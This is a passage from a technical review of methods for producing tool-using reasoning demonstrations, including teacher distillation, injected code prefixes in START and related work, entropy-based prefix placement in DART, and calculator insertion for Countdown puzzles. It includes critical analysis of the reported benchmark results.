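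The yields of these pipelines differ enormously.

| Attempts by | Source | Attempts | Kept | Attempts per kept example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, prompted | Chen and colleagues | 3,000 if one per question | 800 | 3.75 |
| LIMO-Qwen-32B, prompted | Moshkov and colleagues | 1,200,000 | 15,000 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B, after fine-tuning on the 15,000 | Moshkov and colleagues | 700,000 | 260,000 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort with Python, forum problems | Du and colleagues | 680,000 | 466,000 | 1.5 |

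The first round of Moshkov and colleagues was worthwhile despite its low yield, because it turned a model that did not use code into one that produced a usable example every 2.7 attempts. The filters were also much stricter in that round than in any other row of the table, so the 80 attempts per usable example reflect both the filters and the weakness of LIMO-Qwen-32B.

The choice of teacher can matter a great deal even when the problems are the same. Du and colleagues took 50,000 problems shared by the two NVIDIA datasets and made two training sets of 264,000 solutions each, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from an updated R1. A Qwen3-30B model fine-tuned on the gpt-oss-120b solutions scored 77.08% on AIME 2025, against 59.38% with the R1 solutions and 66.25% with an even mixture. The solutions contained no code, so these scores reflect the quality of the teachers' reasoning, not their tool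 use.

### Problems where the tool makes a difference

A grader that reads a program can only guess whether the solution needed it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by having the teacher attempt each problem several times with the interpreter and several times without. They kept the problems on which the teacher did much better with the interpreter, which they call *tool-advantaged* problems. They started with the 347,000 problems in Nemotron-Math and used gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, partly because a small student learned its short programs more easily than another model's long ones.

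They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on trajectories from tool-advantaged problems and, for comparison, another on trajectories from randomly chosen problems. Both models could use the interpreter during the tests.

| Training problems | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 69.6% | 52.3% |
| Tool-advantaged | 75.0% | 53.5% |

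On HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, most of the gain came from training on any tool demonstrations, and choosing the problems added 5.4 points. The researchers kept the average difficulty of the two sets similar, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

The extra 5.4 points come from a small test set. The HMMT set appears to have 30 problems, each attempted eight times, so the difference would be 13 attempts out of 240. On BeyondAIME the difference was 1.2 points, which is too small to tell from chance. Selection probably helps, since it favours problems on which code demonstrably changes the outcome, but one test set this small can't show by how much.

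The selection can also go wrong by chance. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 75% of the time with or without the tool, and makes four attempts each way (both figures are invented). About one time in ten, it will succeed at least two more times with the tool than without it, and the problem will look strongly tool-advantaged. More attempts reduce this error, but each one must be run on every candidate problem, including those the developers later discard. Cheng and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor the size of the gap they required.

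### Dropping long trajectories

After adding some text-only solutions to the training set, which raised the student's HMMT score to 78.3%, Cheng and colleagues also lowered the limit on demonstration length from 32,000 tokens to 16,000. They wanted later reinforcement learning to take less compute, and were surprised when the HMMT score rose again, to 82.5%. The BeyondAIME score barely changed, from 53.0% to 53.3%. The HMMT gain is about 10 attempts out of 240, so it too could be partly luck.

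Their explanation is that a student trained on very long trajectories copies the length without the substance. Long trajectories are also more likely to contain dead ends, repeated checks and rewritten programs, which a filter that checks only the final answer doesn't catch. The limit therefore crudely filters out repetition, but it also removes some good solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long. In Nemotron-Math, about nine in ten solutions have at most 16,000 tokens, so a limit at that length would remove only about a tenth of them.

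Moshkov and colleagues selected in the opposite direction, using only harder problems and only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens in a second round of fine-tuning. Across three model sizes, majority-vote accuracy without tools rose by 1.2 to 3.1 points. With tools it changed by +0.4, −0.4 and −1.2 points. Because they changed difficulty and length together, the result can't separate the two effects. It does agree with Cheng and colleagues' result in that choosing demonstrations for their length did not reliably improve tool use.

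## How does an injected prefix make a cheaper model produce demonstrations?

A prompted teacher is useful only if it follows the prompt, and the teachers that do can be expensive to run. Developers can get around both problems by stopping a model partway through a solution, adding a sentence that reads like a decision to run code, and letting the model continue. The added sentence is called an injected prefix. Models that don't write code when prompted will usually write a program after one.

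### Adding code to an ordinary solution

Chen and colleagues used this method alongside their examples from R1. They took the solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model they wanted to train, so the teacher and the student were the same model. The procedure goes like this:

1. Sample ordinary solutions from the model.
2. Split each solution into parts.
3. Pick some steps at random and insert a sentence there, such as "Wait a minute, maybe I could use some code to double-check my reasoning."
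4. Add a program and its result.
5. Give the model the text so far and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer.
6. To get more programs into the example, repeat the process on the new text.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how they divided the solutions, who wrote the program in step 4, or whether a sandbox ran it. They mention checking for code and a correct answer only when describing R1's responses. The simplest arrangement, which *START* uses, is for the model to write the program itself straight after the prefix and for an interpreter to run it.

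Here is an invented example. The problem asks how many integers from 1 to 999 are divisible by none of 6, 10 and 15. An ordinary solution might read:

> There are 166 multiples of 6, 99 of 10 and 66 of 15, which makes 331. A number divisible by two of these is a multiple of 30, and there are 33 of those for each of the three pairs, so I subtract 99. That excludes 232 numbers, and 999 − 232 = 767. The pairs look right, since the least common multiple is 30 each time. The answer is 767.

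Suppose the random choice falls just after the first 767. The software deletes the last two sentences and puts the prefix in their place:

> That excludes 232 numbers, and 999 − 232 = 767. *Wait a minute, maybe I could use some code to double-check my reasoning.*

```python
print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1000) if n % 6 and n % 10 and n % 15))
```

The interpreter returns 734, and the model continues:

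> 767 is wrong. The multiples of 30 are in all three lists, so I counted them three times and then subtracted them three times. Adding those 33 numbers back brings the excluded total to 265, so the answer is 734.

Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the 32B model on 800 examples from R1 and another on 3,000 examples made by injection. They gave both models an interpreter and eight attempts at each competition's 30 problems.

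| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 51.67% | 33.00% |
| 800 from R1 | 81.67% | 64.17% | 45.42% |
| 3,000 by injection | 72.08% | 65.00% | 47.50% |

They conclude that R1's examples are of higher quality. The AIME 2024 results support this, with the model trained on R1's examples ahead by 23 attempts out of 240. On the other two tests, the model trained on injected examples was ahead by two and five attempts, which is effectively a tie. Each of R1's examples therefore did more, but on two of the three tests a larger number of injected examples did just as well.

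### What "cheaper" rests on

Chen and colleagues say they used the smaller model because R1 requires a lot of computation, but they report no prices, running times or hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the 32B model. However, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 37 billion, so it does only slightly more arithmetic per token than the 32B model.

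The larger difference is in memory. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can't load them without further compression. The 32B model's weights take up 64 gigabytes even at two bytes per parameter, so the same server could run several copies. A team can avoid the memory problem by buying R1's output from a provider and paying by the token.

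A low cost per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per demonstration. Injection raises the yield because nearly every attempt contains code, but it also wastes text. A random insertion point falls halfway through a solution on average, so the model writes a full solution and then replaces its second half. If the new half is about as long as the old one, each attempt uses one and a half solutions' worth of tokens. Developers can reduce this by trying several prefixes on the same solution. Four insertions would use three solutions' worth in total, or three quarters of a solution each.

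### Why a continuation works when an instruction fails

Li, Xue and colleagues tried inserting text because language models work by predicting the next token from everything before it. The chance that a model writes a program at a given point is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{program}) = P(\text{opens a code block} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{writes code} \mid \text{text so far, open block})$$

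An instruction can only raise the first factor, and it appears once, at the start, perhaps thousands of tokens before the model reaches a point where it could open a code block. Suppose a solution has 200 paragraph breaks and the model opens a code block at one in 6,000 breaks (both figures are invented). About 3.3% of its solutions would then contain code, the same rate that the team's detailed prompt achieved with QwQ-32B-Preview.

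An injected prefix opens the code block, so the model's probability of opening one no longer matters. The probability that it writes Python once the block is open was probably always high, because in training text Python nearly always follows the marker that opens a Python block. The model also has no separate record of which tokens it sampled and which ones the software inserted, so a first-person sentence about running some code looks like its own decision, and the likely continuation is to carry it out.

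The marker that opens the code block may matter more than the sentence inserted with it. *START* reports no test of either one alone, but *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows what can happen when the inserted text doesn't open a code block. The researchers inserted corrections into a model's unfinished reasoning. In early runs, the model often ended its reasoning at once, or began the next paragraph with a word like "But" or "Actually" and went back to its own approach. The researchers then rewrote the hints in the model's own style and began each with a statement that the reasoning was not finished, followed by a check to perform and some questions. They also blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and a list of words like "But" for the next 200 tokens.

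An open code block has a similar effect without any blocking, since the model can hardly abandon a program midway. This protection ends when the output arrives. In the invented example, the model could still have read 734 and answered 767, since many models disregard the interpreter's output when it conflicts with their reasoning.

In mathematics, a short prefix followed by a marker that opens a code block was enough to get appropriate code. To get a model to test its own solution to a programming problem, Li, Xue and colleagues had to write a longer prefix that included a code template. The marker gets the model to write a program, but the prefix has to specify which program to write.

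### START's library of prefixes

*START* turns this technique into a full training method. The version published at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, applies it to QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Li, Xue and colleagues wrote six types of prefix for mathematics, each suggesting a different use for code, and had another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, reword them for variety. To compare the types, they fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview separately on 5,000 examples of each type and on a mixture of the same size. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, on which the model averaged 65.2% before fine-tuning.

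| Type | Typical wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Complex calculation | "I can use Python to perform complex calculations for this problem" | 67.0% |
| General | "maybe using python here is a good idea" | 67.3% |
| Logic check | "maybe Python can assist in ensuring our logical deductions are sound" | 69.1% |
| Deeper thinking | "I can think more deeply about this problem through python tools" | 70.3% |
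| Alternative method | "I can use Python to explore an alternative method" | 70.4% |
| Self-reflection | "I can use Python to check if my approach is correct" | 71.3% |
| Mixture | All six types | 72.4% |

The calculation prefix helped least, even though calculation is an interpreter's main strength. This is possibly because the software inserts prefixes at random, so a sentence about complex calculations may appear where none are needed, while a suggestion to check the approach makes sense almost anywhere. The differences between the top three types are too small to rank them, especially as each score seems to come from a single training run.

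*START* inserts prefixes in one of two places. Some go after words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the team found to be among QwQ-32B-Preview's most common conjunctions. These words tend to appear when the model expresses doubt about its work or is about to try something else. *Splicing Hints* blocked the same words because the model abandoned hints at those points. *START* puts the prefix after the word, so the model turns to code when it changes direction. Other prefixes go at the end of the reasoning, just before the model would have stopped to answer.

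For programming problems, the prefix goes right before the model writes its final solution. It starts with a statement that the model will test its code on the problem's examples. Next comes a template with the starter code, the test inputs and the lines that print the results. The prefix ends by opening a Python block for the real program.

### From prefixes to a training set

Li, Xue and colleagues began with about 40,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 programming problems. They built the training data in stages:

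1. QwQ-32B-Preview attempted every problem twice, once without help and once with an injected prefix.
2. The team kept solutions to problems that the model had failed without help and solved with the prefix. They removed repetitive solutions. This left a seed set of 10,000 mathematics solutions and 2,000 programming solutions.
3. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview on the seed set to produce START-0, a model that starts programs without a prefix.
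4. START-0 attempted each problem 16 times. The team scored the attempts, removed repetitive ones, corrected unreasonable passages by hand and kept at most one solution per problem.
5. They fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B-Preview on the new set to produce START.

These numbers come from the first version of the paper. The EMNLP version describes the same stages for mathematics only, with 10,000 solutions in the seed set and 40,000 in the final set, and treats programming as a separate extension. It also adds a filter against incorrect code execution and mentions sampling several times with each prefix.

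START-0 is used only to generate data, like the fine-tuned QwQ-32B in Moshkov and colleagues' pipeline. Keeping one solution per problem stops easy problems from filling the training set. But it also means that 800,000 attempts yield at most 50,000 examples, so a low cost per token matters a lot.

The rule in step 2 favours problems on which the program made a difference, but a problem can also pass by chance, as can happen with the tool-advantaged problems of Cheng and colleagues. If the model solves a problem half the time, with or without a prefix, and gets one attempt each way, the problem passes a quarter of the time.

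Li, Xue and colleagues also tested the rule by training one version of START-0 on solutions chosen this way and another on the same number of solutions chosen only for having a correct answer. The first version averaged 69.0% on the four benchmarks and the second 67.6%. The first scored higher on all four, but by at most 2.3 points.

The reported sizes are hard to reconcile with the method. During data generation, a prefix corrected a wrong solution 33.0% of the time. If QwQ-32B-Preview failed 30% of the 40,000 mathematics problems (an invented rate), one prefix for each of the 12,000 failures would have fixed about 4,000. To reach 10,000 demonstrations, the team would have had to try many prefixes on each failure or keep several solutions to the same problem.

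The size of the final set is also questionable. With at most one solution per problem, START-0 would have had to solve practically all of the 49,969 problems within 16 attempts to produce 50,000 examples. That is unlikely for the programming problems, most of which come from the competition site Codeforces, since the finished model solved only 12.2% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark. The 50,000 may instead be the number of problems the team started with.

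The programs in the data mostly did algebra. While generating the data, the model used SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, 14,469 times, and itertools, which helps to list combinations, 3,131 times. The itertools count probably misses many exhaustive searches, because a plain loop needs no library.

### Prefixes without any training

Developers can also use the prefixes on a finished model. Li, Xue and colleagues waited until the model was about to end its reasoning, inserted a prefix that suggested checking the work in Python, and let it continue to a new ending. They repeated this up to three times, using a different sentence each time. Wrong answers aren't identified at this stage, as they are in data generation, so the software inserts the prefix into every solution.

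| Benchmark | No prefix | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 80.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.5% | 58.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

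The scores never fell from one round to the next, and the largest gains were on competition mathematics. The tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 60% means the model solved one more problem each round. The 47.1% on AIME 2025 doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 30, so that row is less reliable.

Some of the improvement may come from extra thinking time rather than from Python. An earlier method, s1, appends the word "Wait" when a model tries to stop, which makes it reason for longer. Li, Xue and colleagues contrast their method with s1 but report no run in which QwQ-32B-Preview received plain "Wait" prompts instead of Python ones. Such a run would show how much the interpreter added.

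START, the trained model, gained less from the prefixes. Three rounds helped it solve one more AIME 2024 problem, left its AMC score unchanged and lowered its GPQA score by two points. Li, Xue and colleagues suggest that the prefixes add little because START already does these checks while reasoning. With fine-tuning, the developer also doesn't have to intercept every solution.

### Words the model did not choose

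The student learns to imitate sentences that someone else put into its reasoning. This may seem like a flaw, but it is partly intended, because nobody inserts a prefix when the finished model is in use and the model has to write the opening itself. If the developers masked the prefix during training, the student would learn how to continue after one but not how to start.

*START* removes some of the inserted text from its programming examples. Li, Xue and colleagues changed the Python label on the code template to "Debug Code Template" and deleted the placeholders for its output. They give no reason, but a student model that copied the original template might send it to the interpreter unfinished, or write its own output instead of waiting for the real one. They describe no such edits to the mathematics prefixes, and the trained model repeats those prefixes. In a printed solution to a geometry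 problem from AIME 2025, START introduces a program with the library's complex-calculation sentence, word for word.

The injected sentences also express doubts the model had no particular reason to have. In Chen and colleagues' method, the student learns to write "wait a minute" from examples where it was inserted at a random point. Their example sentence presents code as a way to double-check finished work, which encourages delayed code computation. *START*'s variety of prefixes should help with this. Li, Xue and colleagues report that a model trained only on self-reflection prefixes still used its tool in other ways, though they give no figures.

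The second round of generation also helps, because START-0 determines where each program begins and the team keeps only solutions that succeed. Apart from the corrections by hand, the final model therefore learns from text that START-0 generated itself. The original prefixes influence the final model only through their effect on START-0.

The student writes nearly all the text in an injected demonstration, so it already assigns that text high probability. Fine-tuning should therefore mainly change the student's predictions at the prefix and the program, and disturb the rest of its reasoning less than copying a stronger teacher's unfamiliar style would.

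### Interrupting good reasoning

Li, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix can disrupt the model's train of thought. They measured the damage during data generation, when prefixes turned 10.4% of correct solutions into wrong ones. They stress that this is less than a third of the rate at which prefixes fixed wrong solutions. But whether a prefix helps overall also depends on how many solutions were right to begin with. If a model's accuracy is $p$ before the prefix, then afterwards it is

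$$p' = 0.896\,p + 0.330\,(1 - p)$$

A model that is right half the time would improve to 61.3%, while one that is right 90% of the time would fall to 83.9%. The break-even point is about 76%, assuming the two rates are the same for easy and hard problems.

The 33.0% repair rate also has no baseline. A model that discards the end of a failed solution and writes a new one will sometimes succeed without any code. Cutting solutions at the same points and letting the model continue without a prefix would show how much of that rate is due to the program.

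During data generation, broken solutions only waste computation, because the answer check discards them. The check can still pass solutions in which the prefix makes the model stop and run a program it didn't need before reaching the right answer. Chen and colleagues place the prefix at random and have no step that removes these examples. *START*'s seed set should contain fewer of them, because it includes only problems the model failed without the prefix.

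The effect on accuracy also seems to depend on where the prefix goes. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of MATH500 without a prefix, so the formula predicts a fall to 84.3% with one, but the score rose to 92.0% when the prefix came at the end of the reasoning. A prefix at that point leaves the original reasoning intact, and the model can return to its first answer if the program adds nothing.

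## Where in the reasoning should the prefix go?

Chen and colleagues inserted their prefix at a random step, and *START* put its prefixes after words such as "Wait" or at the end of the reasoning. Other teams put theirs at the start of the reasoning, at a step where the model misuses the interpreter, at a point where the model is unsure what to write next, or at an arithmetic mistake.

### The start and the end

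The start of the reasoning is the easiest position to find. With a prompt alone from Li, Tang and colleagues, R1 wrote code on half of 100 problems. They then added a sentence right after the marker that opens the chain of thought, proposing to "solve this problem step by step using multiple python code calls", and R1 wrote code on 90%.

Both rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on problems in general, because the 100 problems came from the training set of Chen and colleagues, which appears to contain only problems that R1 had already solved with code.

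Li, Tang and colleagues used the same sentence on all 820 problems in that set and collected 800 examples. At a 90% rate, one attempt per problem would have produced about 738 solutions with code, so either R1 attempted some problems more than once or some examples contain no code. The researchers don't mention checking the answers, but the program outputs are real because an interpreter ran R1's code as it reasoned.

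The sentence gets R1 to use code, but unlike *START*'s prefixes, it does not open a code block. R1 decides when to use code, so it still did heavy calculations in prose first and rechecked correct outputs by hand.

The end of the reasoning is equally easy to find. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with a word such as "wait", which made the model think further before it wrote its final program. Accuracy improved on mathematics, ordering and optimisation tasks, but results were mixed on spatial, logical and search tasks. *START* also gained from prefixes in this place, and these results add to the doubt about how much of that gain came from Python. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues used the word only at test time, not to build training examples.

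### Where the model misuses the interpreter

To correct the two faults that remained in R1's solutions, Li, Tang and colleagues wrote a prefix for each.

- **Heavy calculation in prose.** When R1 starts a long calculation by hand, the prefix is "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning", followed by the marker that opens a Python block.
- **Doubting a correct output.** When R1 starts to recheck Python's arithmetic, the prefix is "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". It opens no code block, so it relies on the sentence alone to send R1 back to the problem.

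People decided where the prefixes went, in a loop:

1. R1 solves the problem, beginning with the opening sentence described above.
2. An annotator reads the solution and accepts it if it has neither fault.
3. Otherwise, the annotator finds the step where the fault begins and inserts a prefix there.
4. R1 continues from the prefix to a new answer, and the annotator reads the new version.

The loop ends when the annotator accepts a solution or the budget for that problem runs out. If $\tau^{(i)}$ is the solution after $i$ rounds, $t$ the faulty step and $h_i$ the prefix, the next version is

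$$\tau^{(i+1)} = \tau^{(i)}_{<t} \oplus h_i \oplus \pi\left(P \oplus \tau^{(i)}_{<t} \oplus h_i\right)$$

where $\tau^{(i)}_{<t}$ is the text before the faulty step and the last term is R1's continuation, including any interpreter output. Everything R1 wrote after the fault disappears, so each round can introduce new faults for the annotator to find.

The AIME problem on which the two prefixes saved about 5,000 tokens shows where they go. Two different solids each have six identical rhombus faces, with diagonals of $\sqrt{21}$ and $\sqrt{31}$, and the problem asks for the ratio of their volumes. A little geometry shows that every edge has length $\sqrt{13}$ and that the cosine $c$ of the angle between edges is 5/26 in one solid and −5/26 in the other. The volume is then

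$$V = 13\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{1 - 3c^2 + 2c^3}$$

Working this out by hand for both values of $c$ involves fractions such as 15,876/17,576. The annotator inserted the first prefix where R1 began calculating the two volumes. In the finished example, SymPy returns $63\sqrt{2}/2$ and $31\sqrt{2}$, a ratio of 63/62. The second prefix stopped R1 from checking those values by hand.

### From 30 examples to 830

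Li, Tang and colleagues first tried having DeepSeek-V3 and R1 choose the positions, but found the results too imprecise, so they placed the prefixes manually on 30 AIME problems from before 2024. They don't say how far off the models' positions were. Small errors could matter, because a prefix inserted after the model has finished a calculation in prose produces another example of code that only checks the result.

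They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on these 30 examples and had the model attempt each of the 820 problems several times. They removed solutions that had wrong answers or showed either fault, then added the original 30, for a total of 830 examples.

They don't explain how they detected the faults in so many solutions. A language model may have been good enough for this, since deciding whether a solution contains a fault is easier than finding the exact step where it begins. Their description of the last training stage is also inconsistent. According to the main text, they trained the original 32B model on the 830 examples, but according to the appendix, they continued training the model they had already trained on the first 30.

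### Fewer tokens, similar accuracy

Training on the 30 examples alone cut the 32B model's token use on AIME 2024 by about 30%, with almost no change in accuracy. After training on the 830 examples, the model used 40% to 50% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than a model trained on the 800 opening-sentence examples. Across all five mathematics test sets, it used 36.3% fewer tokens than the model it started from (p < 0.001 on the pooled problems). It saved tokens on both correct and wrong answers.

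The targeted prefixes did not make the model more accurate overall than the opening sentence. The model trained on opening-sentence examples averaged 81.8% over the five test sets, and the model trained on targeted prefixes averaged 81.3%. The targeted model scored higher on AIME 2025 (67.1% to 65.0%) and slightly lower on the other four. It also did better when both models had a tight token limit.

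The two training sets differ in more than the position of the prefixes. Only the 830 examples went through a filter that removed both faults. Applying that filter to the opening-sentence solutions might have saved many of the same tokens without hand annotation. The 30 examples used on their own to train a model skipped the filtering stage, but annotators had accepted them only if they were free of the faults, which amounts to the same filter. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that *START*'s random placement may make poorer use of the interpreter, but they report no run with their own prefixes at random positions.

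### What the model used its code for

Training on the targeted examples also changed what the model used its programs for. It used 48.9% of them to check an existing result, compared with either 68.2% or 82.4% for the model trained on opening-sentence examples. The study reports both of the higher figures, as did its first version, *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The 68.2% figure is safer because it is reported alongside 31.8% for calculation, and the two add up to 100%.

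DeepSeek-V3 sorted the programs into the two classes, but some are hard to classify. In one solution the model writes that it will verify something using Python, but the program finds the coordinates of a point, which the model has not yet worked out in the printed text. A classifier that went by the wording would count this program as a check.

Two solutions to an AIME 2024 problem illustrate the change. The problem is to find the smallest sphere that can contain every rectangular box with surface area 54 and volume 23, which means finding the box with the longest diagonal. The model trained on opening-sentence examples worked out the sides of that box, 2, 2 and 23/4, in prose and used its only program to confirm the surface area, volume and diagonal. The model trained on targeted examples assumed that two sides were equal, reduced the problem to $a^3 - 27a + 46 = 0$, and used SymPy to solve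 it.

The second solution also has flaws. SymPy returned two positive roots, 2 and about 3.9, and the model said only 2 was valid. The other root also gives a real box, but its diagonal is shorter, so the answer was still correct. The model then wrote a program to search numerically for a longer diagonal, but started from the box it had already found. Such a search looks for improvements near its starting point, so it could easily have missed a longer diagonal elsewhere.

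The model also used code outside mathematics. On chemistry questions from GPQA, it used RDKit, a chemistry library that did not appear in its training examples or prompts, in 81.3% of cases. It also used 29% fewer tokens than the model it started from. The starting model never used RDKit, but it apparently had no interpreter, so the comparison shows little about what it could have done with one.

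### Where the model is least certain

*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* describes DART, a method that chooses positions automatically while it trains a model by reinforcement learning. It uses the six types of prefix from *START* and looks for positions where the model is unsure how to continue. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives the token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$, the entropy there is

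$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 1.39 when four are. The researchers reason that a model has more room to try a different approach when it continues from an uncertain position, because from a confident one it mostly repeats a line of thought it has already settled on.

For each training problem, DART builds a tree of solutions:

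1. The model writes two ordinary solutions.
2. The software considers positions that directly follow the end of a clause, ignores the last fifth of each solution, and takes the six positions with the highest entropy.
3. It computes how likely the model would have been to write each of the six prefixes at each of those positions. It then draws one of the 36 combinations at random, favouring the likelier ones.
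4. It inserts that prefix at that position. The model writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the model continues to an answer. This happens twice, which gives two new endings.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat two more times, and later prefixes may go into endings that earlier rounds produced.

This produces eight solutions, two of them without an inserted prefix. The draw in step 3 is random because always taking the likeliest combination would have kept producing the same few prefixes.

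The software then gives each solution a score of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value $r(s)$ of any segment $s$ of the tree is the average score of the solutions that pass through it. Each segment's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its tokens, is

$$A(s) = \big(r(s) - r(\text{root})\big) + \big(r(s) - r(\text{parent})\big)$$

The first term compares the segment with the whole tree, and the second compares it with the segment it branched from. In an invented example with one round of branching, the model writes two solutions in prose, A and B, and both are wrong. The software inserts a prefix partway through A, and the model writes two new endings from there, both correct. Two of the four solutions are correct, so the root has a value of 0.5.

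| Segment | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of A, shared by three solutions | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| Original ending of A, in prose | 0 | −1.17 |
| Each new ending, with code | 1 | +0.83 |
| Solution B | 0 | −1.00 |

If training scored only whole solutions, the beginning of A would be rewarded in two solutions and penalised in the third. The tree gives it a single positive advantage and penalises the prose ending instead. Replacing this scheme with one advantage for each whole solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.5% to 70.6% and calls per attempt from 10.7 to 6.8.

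Training leaves out the interpreter's output but includes the words of the prefix, and the software inserts nothing at test time.

### Does the position matter?

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 2,795 problems, each of which the model had solved in at most three of five attempts. They also trained a version with the prefixes at random positions and the other settings unchanged. This comparison is the most direct test of position in any of these studies.

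| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| Reinforcement learning in prose only | 69.2% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| DART, random positions | 66.8% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| DART, high-entropy positions | 73.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% |

The model scored 5 to 7 points higher on every test with prefixes at high-entropy positions than with prefixes at random positions. With random positions, it did worse than a model trained entirely in prose, so badly placed prefixes can cancel the benefit of the interpreter. Both versions made around 10 calls per attempt on the AIME tests, so the gap comes from the quality of the calls or of the reasoning around them.

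Uncertainty may not account for the whole difference. The high-entropy positions always follow the end of a clause, but the only restriction the researchers mention for the random positions is that they avoid the last fifth of a solution. If random prefixes sometimes landed in the middle of a sentence, the test partly measures the harm of interrupting a sentence. Choosing random positions only from the ends of clauses would separate that harm from the effect of uncertainty.

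The results for the larger Qwen3-8B are weaker. DART scored 68.9% on AIME 2024 and 57.6% on AIME 2025, while UTIR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards early use of code, scored 69.1% and 61.1%. DART scored higher on both tests when each model had eight attempts per problem.

The researchers also report that at the start of training, on 36% of the problems, both prose solutions were wrong but at least one branch with code was correct. But each tree has six branches with code and only two prose solutions. A hypothetical model that solved each problem 40% of the time with or without code, in independent attempts, would produce this outcome 34% of the time. The 36% figure is therefore weak evidence that the code helped.

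Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, question whether entropy identifies the right positions. They restarted a model's solutions from many tokens and compared how often the new endings were correct. Tokens with higher entropy did not consistently lead to more varied outcomes. Some had high entropy only because several words would fit, such as "so" or "therefore". The most uncertain positions were also spread throughout the reasoning instead of clustering around tool calls.

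Wang and colleagues' alternative score combines entropy with an estimate of how much recent training has raised the probability of the text that follows. A 7B model trained with this score averaged 62.2% over ten benchmarks, against 58.3% for a method that branches at uncertain tokens after tool calls. The two methods also assign credit differently, so the better positions may explain only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues insert no prefixes, so their result is only indirect evidence about DART. DART may also avoid some of the misleading positions because it prefers those where the prefix is likely.

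### Where the arithmetic is wrong

A program can find arithmetic errors, whereas identifying faults such as a tedious calculation takes judgement. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, relied on this to place calculator calls in solutions to Countdown puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must use arithmetic to reach a target from three or four given numbers, using every number exactly once. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11)/(48 − 46).

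They began with an existing set of worked solutions, some of them wrong, and rebuilt it automatically:

1. If a solution contains a wrong calculation, the software cuts the text there and corrects the value. If only the final answer is wrong, the software keeps the whole text and adds a calculator check that exposes the mistake.
2. A model already fine-tuned on the original solutions writes several continuations.
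3. The software chooses the shortest continuation with a correct answer. If there is none, it takes the answer from an exact solver.
4. The new example joins the first part, the calculator call and the continuation.

If the original solution was already correct, the software adds a calculator call that confirms it.

In one of the printed solutions, a model without a calculator wrote that −5 + 11 = −4. This procedure would cut the solution at that line, change −4 to 6, add a call that returns 6, and have the model continue. Read literally, the procedure puts the corrected value in the prose before the call, so the calculator would only confirm a number the student has just read, as it does in the examples that were correct from the start. The student would learn to use the calculator as a check. A model that had further training does this in one printed solution, where it works out 88/2 =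 44 in prose and then calls the calculator on the whole expression.

Fine-tuning on the rebuilt examples gave a pass@1 of 35.8% on 1,024 new puzzles, compared with 26.4% for fine-tuning on the original solutions. The calculator may not account for the whole gain, because rebuilding the examples also corrected arithmetic mistakes and wrong answers, which could help a student model even without a tool. Training a model on the corrected text with the calculator calls removed would show how much the calls contributed.

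Adding the solver's answers is questionable. They appear in examples where no continuation succeeded, so the student trains on failed reasoning and then a correct answer that doesn't follow from it. Placing calls at wrong sums also can't help a model that calculates correctly but tries the wrong combinations. Xu and Wang found that such planning errors were much more common in puzzles with four numbers than with three.

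### Human effort and scale

The time needed to place prefixes by hand grows with the number of examples. If an annotator needs 20 minutes to read and correct one version of a solution, and each problem takes three rounds (both figures are invented), 30 problems take 30 hours. At that rate, *START*'s seed set of 10,000 mathematics solutions would take 10,000 hours. Li, Tang and colleagues trained a model on the 30 examples and filtered its output to get 800 more, without placing any further prefixes by hand.

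The opening sentence needs no annotators, and the resulting model was just as accurate. Careful placement by hand saves tokens on every answer, so it makes most sense when the finished model will answer many questions. A developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to pay for it.

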